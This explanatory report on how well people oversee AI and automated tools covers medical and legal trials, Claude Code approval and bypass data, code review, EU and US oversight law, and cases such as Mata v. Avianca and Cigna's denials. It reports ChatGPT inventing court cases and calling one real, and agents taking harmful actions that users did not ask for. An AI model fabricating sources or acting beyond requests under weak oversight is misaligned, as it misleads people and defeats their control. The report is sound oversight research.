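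That review covered 274 trials, published from 2023 to mid-2026, in which people made repeated decisions. Three-quarters took place in a laboratory or used invented cases, and only 51 trials examined whether the effect changed with exposure. Wang and Baiocchi used an AI research tool to search and screen the papers, and corrected its extracted data by hand.

These trials are vulnerable to this problem to different degrees. The Wisconsin judge saw the score in some cases and not in others. Imai and colleagues looked for carry-over from one case to the next and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak. The Nigerian health workers wrote an unassisted plan for every patient, knowing that advice would follow, which may have made them less thorough. MASAI randomised women, not radiologists, so a radiologist who read scans for both groups could have carried habits from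 one to the other.

The Kenyan trial kept each officer in the same group throughout. But some officers in the comparison group may have used AI Consult before the trial, because the earlier study took place in the same network. The trial also lasted less than three months, which is too short to show much about skill.

Wang and Baiocchi assume in their mathematics that the tool makes a single recommendation and does not change during the trial. Neither assumption holds for language models, because their answers depend on what the user asks and companies replace the models every few months. The basic objection still applies, but the size of the error is harder to calculate.

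### Field results, laboratory results and the catch rate

MASAI's results look far more encouraging than those of most laboratory experiments on catching errors, partly because of the comparison it made. Field trials usually compare people with the tool against people without it, because a hospital wants to know whether the tool improves on its present practice. MASAI had no group in which the AI read scans alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' laboratory average was also positive when they compared people with and without AI, and was negative only when they compared the pair with the better of the person and the AI alone.

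Real tools also tend to make fewer errors than the ones in experiments, so users can miss most of the errors and still do better overall. The Kenyan reviewers, for example, objected to only about 4 per cent of red alerts. The Swedish researchers redesigned the work around the AI so that radiologists gave more attention to the riskiest scans, while most laboratory participants just saw an answer and had to decide whether to believe it.

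Language-model advice shows the opposite pattern, with large gains on written cases and small or uncertain ones in clinics. A written case already contains the relevant facts, but in a clinic the health worker has to ask the right questions and record the answers before the model can use them. Abaluck and colleagues tested the effect of missing information by giving the model the doctors' observations instead of the health workers'. Its advice on laboratory tests improved, so missing information was part of the problem, but the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's.

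Few of these trials measured the catch rate, partly because doing so requires judging every output, not just recording a result for every patient. The better the tool, the more outputs reviewers must read to find enough errors. The 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts in the Kenyan sample would pin down a catch rate near 50 per cent only to within about 15 percentage points either way. To find 100 such alerts, reviewers would have to read about 2,400.

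Planting errors would take far fewer resources, but ethics committees are unlikely to allow it when the advice affects real patients. Researchers can plant them in test cases instead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that compared physicians who received some erroneous recommendations with physicians who received only correct ones. Such a trial can show how far bad advice misleads trained doctors, but not how alert they would be at the end of a shift after a week of correct advice from the tool.

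Screening programmes could also study errors without planting them, because many real errors come to light over time. Two years after a mammogram, researchers know which women developed cancer, what score the AI had given them and whether a radiologist had called them back. They could then count how often the radiologist found a cancer that the AI had scored low.

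## Records of everyday use

Hospital software logs the warnings that doctors dismiss, and coding tools log the commands that programmers approve. These logs usually don't show whether the suggestion was right, so researchers have to find that out another way.

### Medication alerts

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the prescribing software checks the order against details such as the patient's allergies, other medicines and kidney function. If it finds a conflict, it shows a warning. The doctor can change the order or override the warning, often giving a reason such as "will monitor".

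*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found alert override rates from 46 to 96 per cent. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors checked a set of overrides against patients' records and published guidelines.

| Type of warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
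| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Risk to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

Reviewers within a study usually agreed, so the wide ranges probably come from differences in the studies' alert systems, patients and standards. Doctors had the best record on allergy warnings, which they often dismissed because the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction.

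Prescribers can override warnings at similar rates but differ greatly in how often those overrides are appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, prescribers at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals overrode 60 per cent of 24,849 drug interaction warnings. Reviewers judged 68 per cent of a sample of those overrides appropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78 per cent of 4,120 kidney warnings, and only 29 per cent of the sampled overrides were appropriate. If both samples were typical, prescribers wrongly overrode about 19 of every 100 interaction warnings and 55 of every 100 kidney warnings. The figure for interaction warnings may be too high, because that sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often.

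More than a quarter of the inappropriate overrides in the interaction study put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure. But the reviewers checked only overrides, so these studies measure underreliance on warnings, not overreliance. If a doctor withdrew a necessary drug because of a false alarm, the log would show only an accepted warning.

False alarms are the usual explanation for high override rates. Suppose 1 prescription in 100 is dangerous, and the software flags 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones. In 1,000 prescriptions, it raises 9 real alarms and 99 false ones. A doctor who dismisses them all without reading is right 92 per cent of the time, and may never learn that the other 9 were real, because many risky drug combinations do no visible harm. The doctor therefore learns to keep dismissing alarms. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy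 alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the result as a habit that causes clinicians to overlook true warnings.

The kidney study fits this account. Prescribers who triggered 20 or fewer of these warnings overrode 70 per cent on average, while the 40 who triggered more overrode 90.5 per cent. Those 40 may have treated sicker patients and had better reasons to override. But the 25 prescribers who overrode most often had slightly fewer appropriate overrides than the rest, so greater expertise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

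### Approval prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of plans, although rejecting a plan may just mean wanting a different one. Developers in METR's first trial accepted fewer than half of the AI's code suggestions.

The 97 per cent covers only the prompts people still saw. About 62 per cent of users had at some point turned on the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. About half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

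Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, but also notes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Either would produce a high approval rate. All three users below approve 970 of 1,000 prompts:

| | Dangerous requests | Dangerous requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user, risky agent | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
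| Careful user, safer agent | 5 | 4 | 26 | 80% |
| User who rejects at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 3% |

If a share *e* of requests is dangerous, and the user rejects a share *c* of the dangerous ones and *f* of the harmless ones, the approval rate is

1 − *ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*.

The approval rate alone cannot determine three unknowns, but it does limit the catch rate, because users cannot have caught more dangerous requests than they rejected in total. At 97 per cent approval, the catch rate is at most 0.03/*e*, where *e* is the share of requests that are dangerous. If one request in ten were dangerous, users would be catching at most 30 per cent of the dangerous ones. If only one in a thousand were, users could be catching all of them or none.

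Researchers can measure *c* directly by planting errors. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment, and one prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

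The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Adding a second check by equally inattentive people would therefore have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point. However, the testers' own code was not at risk, and people may look harder when it is. Anthropic also gives no comparable figure for harmless commands blocked by mistake, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053.

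Companies could also learn more from ordinary logs. They could have experts grade a random sample of both approved and rejected requests, which would supply all three unknowns. They could compare approval rates for risky and harmless commands, since a user who approves both equally often is not telling them apart. They could also measure how long users take to approve, since someone who approves a 200-line change in three seconds has not read it. If a company released a worse version of its model and approvals did not fall, that would strongly suggest that users were not checking.

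Anthropic had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model judged that 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the results from the planted commands, because users chose their own mode and the systems may have flagged different kinds of session in each.

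### Who decides in a coding session

People direct an agent in more ways than by approving its actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

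On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80 per cent of the execution decisions. These figures are plausible but depend on how the classifier interpreted the sessions. Anthropic compared its classifiers with a stronger model, which agreed on most sessions, and with automatic records, which can show that code changed but not whose idea the change was. Anthropic says human labels would be hard to use as a standard because the sessions may be too long and complex.

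Attribution is difficult even for a careful reader. The analysts in the farming-cooperative trial usually followed the agent, yet about half called the recommendation more their own than the agent's. If an agent argues for measuring yield per hectare and the user replies "yes, do that", crediting the decision to either one alone ignores the other's part in it. The percentages also weight all decisions equally, even when a user makes seven small planning decisions and Claude makes the three important ones.

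The study suggests how much output users have to review. Each user prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. Reading all of that would take ten minutes at 240 words a minute, and code is slower to read than prose. The users best able to check the output also received the most of it. In sessions where Claude rated the user an expert at the task, each prompt produced about 3,200 words, compared with 600 for novices.

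About 15 per cent of novice sessions ended in success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 per cent of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher. More knowledgeable users may be better at catching errors. But the expertise rating depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a user could be rated more expert because the session went well.

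### Code review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per developer rose from about 21 a month to 44. The researchers attribute a rise of roughly 50 per cent to each developer's own use of AI, and cannot tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI.

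The company's total pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The numbers in the table are approximate because they combine these shares with the growth in volume.

| For every 100 pull requests at the start | At the start | By April 2026 |
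|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold, and the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

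An approval without comments is as ambiguous as an approved prompt. The reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong, perhaps because an automated reviewer had already pointed out the obvious faults. He et al. looked for damage after the code was merged and found little. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written code was not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. This makes a sudden drop in quality unlikely. However, someone has to notice a fault before reversing it, so slow or hidden damage would not appear in these figures.

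There was also some evidence that reviewers were careful. Pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9 per cent more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merging.

A wider sample suggests that code review has become less thorough in general. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. Between early 2024 and June 2026, comments per thousand lines fell by 64 per cent for AI-assisted pull requests and by 54 per cent for the others, some of which probably contained AI-written code that left no trace. Longer pull requests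 could explain part of the fall, since making the same number of comments on twice as much code halves the rate.

Code reviewers increasingly use AI themselves. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 89 per cent reported checking whether AI comments on the code were valid. Interviews suggested that teams adopt AI review because they have more code to get through. AI review may help them find faults, but it also gives them a second set of suggestions to check.

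If people are still a bottleneck, software releases should grow more slowly than code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Code completion raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40 per cent. The cumulative increase reached 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous ones. MIT Sloan reports that projects rose by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. App marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but total use of apps did not grow.

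Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. A standard production formula with that elasticity, giving AI effort *A* and human effort *H* equal weight, is

output = ((*A*⁻³ + *H*⁻³)/2)^(−1/3).

If both start at 1 and *A* rises to 2.8, output grows by 24 per cent. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows how a large gain in one part of the work can lead to a much smaller gain in output.

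People review code, but they also decide what to build and whether it is worth releasing. The gap between commits and releases could therefore mean that people are holding back weak code, or that they are producing a lot of code nobody needs. At the company He and colleagues studied, merging kept pace with writing largely because people no longer reviewed all the code.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

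Before-and-after records can also show whether people lose the ability to work without a tool. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor still has to find any adenomas it misses.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and switched it off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors got used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000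 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise searching less because the software does it reliably, and turn their attention to other parts of the examination. They recommend regular practice with the AI off.

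The last row of the table complicates both accounts. Doctors using the software found adenomas in fewer patients than before it arrived, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. If the software helped and nothing else had changed, they should have found adenomas in more patients. Either exposure to AI had made the doctors worse even with its help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

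There is good reason to suspect that a change in the mix of patients affected the result. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations of the kind studied in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* also lists seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

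Chance may have contributed too. The centre with the highest detection rate, 39.7 per cent, had the largest fall, about 12 points. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three, even if nobody's skill changes. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed almost the same. These adenomas matter most for cancer, but they are too rare for the study to rule out a small change. In a reply to critics, including van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as a source of hypotheses to test.

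If the loss was real, these figures also illustrate the distortion that Wang and Baiocchi warned of. Comparing only the two later groups suggests that the software produced a gain of about 3 points, although both groups did worse than doctors had before it was introduced.

Later studies have not found the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (polyps are growths that may or may not be adenomas).

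| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after losing the software. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by 7 per cent, with a confidence interval from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. This interval allows for a modest loss, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. The comparison is imperfect because the Norwegian study left out smaller polyps, which may be the ones a less attentive doctor misses most.

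Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it. Any harm may therefore fade after doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the software much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) tracked three years of examinations at a hospital that had the software in half of its examination rooms. Detection in examinations without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But the study had no group that never used the software, and doctors can improve a good deal in three years anyway, so ordinary learning could have hidden a small loss of skill.

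## Legal requirements for human control, and cases where it failed

Researchers judge control by what people do with a tool's suggestions. Most laws that distinguish assistance from automated decisions instead base the distinction on the maker's intended use for the tool, or on whether a person could have overruled it. These laws are therefore better at securing formal control than effective control, which courts and regulators tend to examine only after something has gone wrong.

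### High-risk systems and exemptions in the EU

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as lifts. Others are used for specific purposes in eight listed areas, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and the courts. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, but an ordinary spell checker is not.

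Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not change whether a system's purpose puts it on the high-risk list. For example, a company can't take its software for ranking job applicants off the list by having a recruiter approve each result.

Some tools on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if they pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence decisions. To qualify, a tool must meet at least one of four conditions, according to the European Commission's *Article 6*. The table gives examples from the draft guidelines and from Recital 53, a passage in the Act's preamble.

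| Condition in Article 6(3) | Likely to be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting university applications by the level applied for | Ranking the applications, or labelling documents "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Polishing the language of a drafted document, or flagging contradictions in it | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Showing that a teacher's grades are inconsistent | Working out criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
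| Preparatory task | Indexing or translating files | Preparing material in a way that materially influences the decision |

A system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. The Commission also treats linked tools as one system. If an agent files visa documents, scores the applicant and drafts a refusal, the filing therefore can't be exempted separately.

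If a company markets a general-purpose assistant for almost any use and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the assistant's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant screening job applicants.

The exemptions have a weak point, because they assume that a tool that prepares a decision leaves the decision itself to someone else. In the farming-cooperative trial, the agent's leanings on questions of method predicted the analysts' final recommendations well. A program that summarises a long asylum file may have a similar influence, because it affects which facts the official notices. The guidelines would rule out an exemption if that influence is material, but the provider assesses this itself before selling the tool. The provider must document its reasoning and register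 the system, but Article 6 does not require an experiment with users.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company.

### Human oversight under Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The system's design and documentation must enable them to understand its abilities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

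This law is unusual in naming a psychological bias, but it is unclear how much that will help. The students in the early cockpit experiment knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Warning people about a slanted writing assistant did not reduce its influence on their opinions. A provider could describe automation bias clearly in the manual without helping users catch more errors.

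*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers, who build a system, and deployers, who use it in their work. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, but the deployer sets the workload and decides whether staff have to justify disagreeing with the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but neither article mentions the time they need for oversight.

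When a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example by matching a face on camera to a database, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. If both checkers see the same high match score first, they may well make the same mistake.

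Effective oversight will also be hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover it. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button works, but measuring how often overseers catch errors takes far longer.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The duties will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

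Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. Companies that follow such standards are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, so whether a warning in the manual is enough could depend in practice on a standard on oversight.

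### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which for contracts and consent include at least the right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

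Under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee approve each result. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must provide meaningful oversight.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, went further. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked what data it held on her, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

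The court held that the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges also said the law would have a gap if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision. OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision, and the bank could not have given one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

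Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding that banks nearly always follow a low score. This brings the law closer to a test of effective control, because a bank's right to ignore the score did not settle the question.

But a bank that follows a score nearly every time may still check it, as with approval prompts. The court also gave no figure for "strongly". If regulators looked only at how often a bank departs from the score, the bank could appear more independent by approving a few low scorers at random, without judging applicants any better.

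The Commission has proposed a change that would weaken Article 22, currently a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the campaign group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among member states left the change out. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that member states' governments agreed a position on the wider package in October 2026, but Parliament did not yet have one. Article 22 therefore remains in force unchanged.

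### Medical software in the United States

American law draws the line for medical software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Decision-support software does not count as a medical device, and so needs no clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets all of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
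- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram fails the first condition, however carefully radiologists check it. Software that warns of an interaction between two drugs will usually meet all four. In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails the last condition because the clinician has too little time for review. The FDA therefore gives some weight to the time available, which the EU's articles on oversight do not mention.

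In 2022 the FDA expected software exempt from its device rules to offer a list of options, partly because of automation bias. It relaxed this in guidance revised in January 2026. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only that one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The fourth condition concerns what a clinician is able to do. Prescribers can usually see why a drug warning has appeared, yet reviewers judged many of their overrides inappropriate. Language models make the condition harder to apply because the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. A clinician can check a quoted guideline against the original, but if an explanation has no source, they can judge little except whether it sounds plausible.

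The American Medical Association sorts medical AI by the work the machine does. These classes are part of the coding system that American doctors use to describe and bill their services.

| Class | What the machine does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analysing it or drawing conclusions | Interprets the data and reports |
| Augmentative | Analyses or measures data to produce a clinically meaningful result | Interprets the result and reports |
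| Autonomous | Interprets the data and reaches a conclusion by itself | Takes no part in the interpretation |

The meaning of "assistive" is much narrower here than in ordinary use. Transpara, the software in the Swedish screening trial, scored each mammogram as well as marking it, so it fits "augmentative" better. The autonomous class has three levels. At the first, the machine offers a diagnosis or treatment options, but a doctor has to act before anything happens, so it would still be assistive AI in the ordinary sense. At the second, the machine starts the process and gives the doctor a chance to override it. At the third, the doctor has to take the initiative to contest it. How carefully the doctor checks the output doesn't affect which class a tool belongs to.

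### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and others required officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that all of them assume people can reliably judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, and that the evidence does not support this assumption.

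Green concluded that if officials cannot do this job, a rule that assigns it to them gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty or unfair algorithm, point to the official who makes the final decision, and avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all. The vendor can say that its product only advises, so both it and the agency can blame the official when harm follows.

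Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that one is appropriate for the decision and that experiments support any human oversight it plans. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

The experiments on catching errors support the first part of this argument, but less consistently than Green's conclusion requires. The Wisconsin judge made better bail decisions than the risk score alone, and raters in Google DeepMind's study did better than a fact-checking AI on the sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest. These results suggest that oversight can work in some settings. Green's proposal already allows for that, since an agency with such evidence could go ahead.

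The claim about legitimacy is harder to test. It implies that some agencies would have rejected or fixed an algorithm if they had not been able to point to a human overseer. An experiment that measures how often overseers catch errors can't test this. Researchers would have to compare the algorithms adopted by similar agencies with and without oversight rules.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) offer a partial reply in *Humans in the Loop*. Besides correcting errors, people in these systems may give reasons, take responsibility, slow a process down or treat the person affected with respect. A benefits officer who never catches a mistake in a score may still hear the claimant's side and explain how to appeal. But each of these jobs needs different training and powers, so a law that requires only "a human" may put someone in the role who can do none of them well.

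The person affected by a decision can also check it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that writing on oversight usually centres on the judge or doctor using the system, and asks whether the person they are judging can understand and question the decision. OQ suspected errors in her data that no bank employee had reason to look for. However, many people never appeal, which limits this check.

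The disagreement matters most where nobody has tested the oversight. Green would make the agency wait for evidence, but the existing process also makes mistakes, and people suffer from them in the meantime. If a new tool would halve wrongful benefit refusals even with useless oversight, waiting does harm. An agency that has not tested anything cannot know whether its tool would do this.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

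In *Mata v. Avianca*, a man sued an airline over a knee injury from a serving cart. In 2023 his lawyers filed a document that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. That June, a federal judge in New York found that one lawyer had done the research with ChatGPT and a colleague had signed the document without reading any of the cases.

The airline's lawyers reported that they could not find several of the decisions, and the judge ordered copies. The researching lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and its answer was yes. The two lawyers then filed supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, mainly because they stood by the cases after others questioned them. He saw nothing wrong in principle with using a reliable AI tool for help, but held that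 lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

A citation is one of the easiest outputs to check, since a lawyer can look up a case in a minute or two. But the lawyer who did the research told the court he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent a case, and when he did become suspicious, he asked ChatGPT. Making checks easier therefore helps only if the person sees a reason to check.

Similar filings followed in many countries. A database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin passed 500 court decisions about invented material in late 2025, including cases in which people represented themselves. The failure is therefore a recurring one, but the database can't show how often lawyers miss false citations, because courts don't rule on the ones that lawyers delete before filing. If other people discover half of the false citations that reach a court, the 500 known cases would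 mean that 1,000 got past lawyers. Lawyers would then have caught 9 per cent of the false citations if AI tools had invented 1,100, and 95 per cent if the tools had invented 20,000.

### Insurance denials signed in seconds

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. The software checked whether the diagnosis code on a claim was one that Cigna accepted as a reason for the test or treatment. If it was not, the software proposed a denial for a company doctor to sign. Citing internal documents and former employees, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former company doctor described submitting denials 50 at a time without opening patients' files.

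These findings come from a news organisation, not a court. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting software and not AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that patients had already received the care before the review. Patients brought a class action in California, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of it to continue. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

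Whether or not PxDx is AI, the arrangement is the same as with assistive AI, in which software proposes a decision and a professional with the power to refuse signs it. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take doctors 100 hours. Reading each file for even three minutes would have taken 15,000 hours. If the figures are right, nobody reviewed most of the claims individually.

They do not show how many denials were wrong. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, the codes may be enough to decide the claim, and a doctor who reads the file will reach the same answer. In that case, the objection is that the company presented an automated decision as a doctor's judgement. But if some files would have justified payment, the doctors had no chance of noticing.

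Since January 2025, California law has required a licensed professional to decide whether care is medically necessary and to consider the patient's own clinical history. It also bars AI from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. Requiring only a signature would have changed nothing at Cigna, where doctors already signed the decisions. A duty to consider the patient's history is more useful because an inspector can check whether each doctor spent enough time to have considered it.

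### The strike on a school in Minab

In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

The cause is in dispute. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) covers press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that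 he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

The three reported causes would be different failures of control. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful officer could have checked the target against the file and found no discrepancy. Over-reliance would mean that someone had the means to notice the mistake but trusted the system instead. If warnings went unheeded, someone did notice, and the chain of command failed. More than one of these could be true, but only in the last two did people fail to use control they had.

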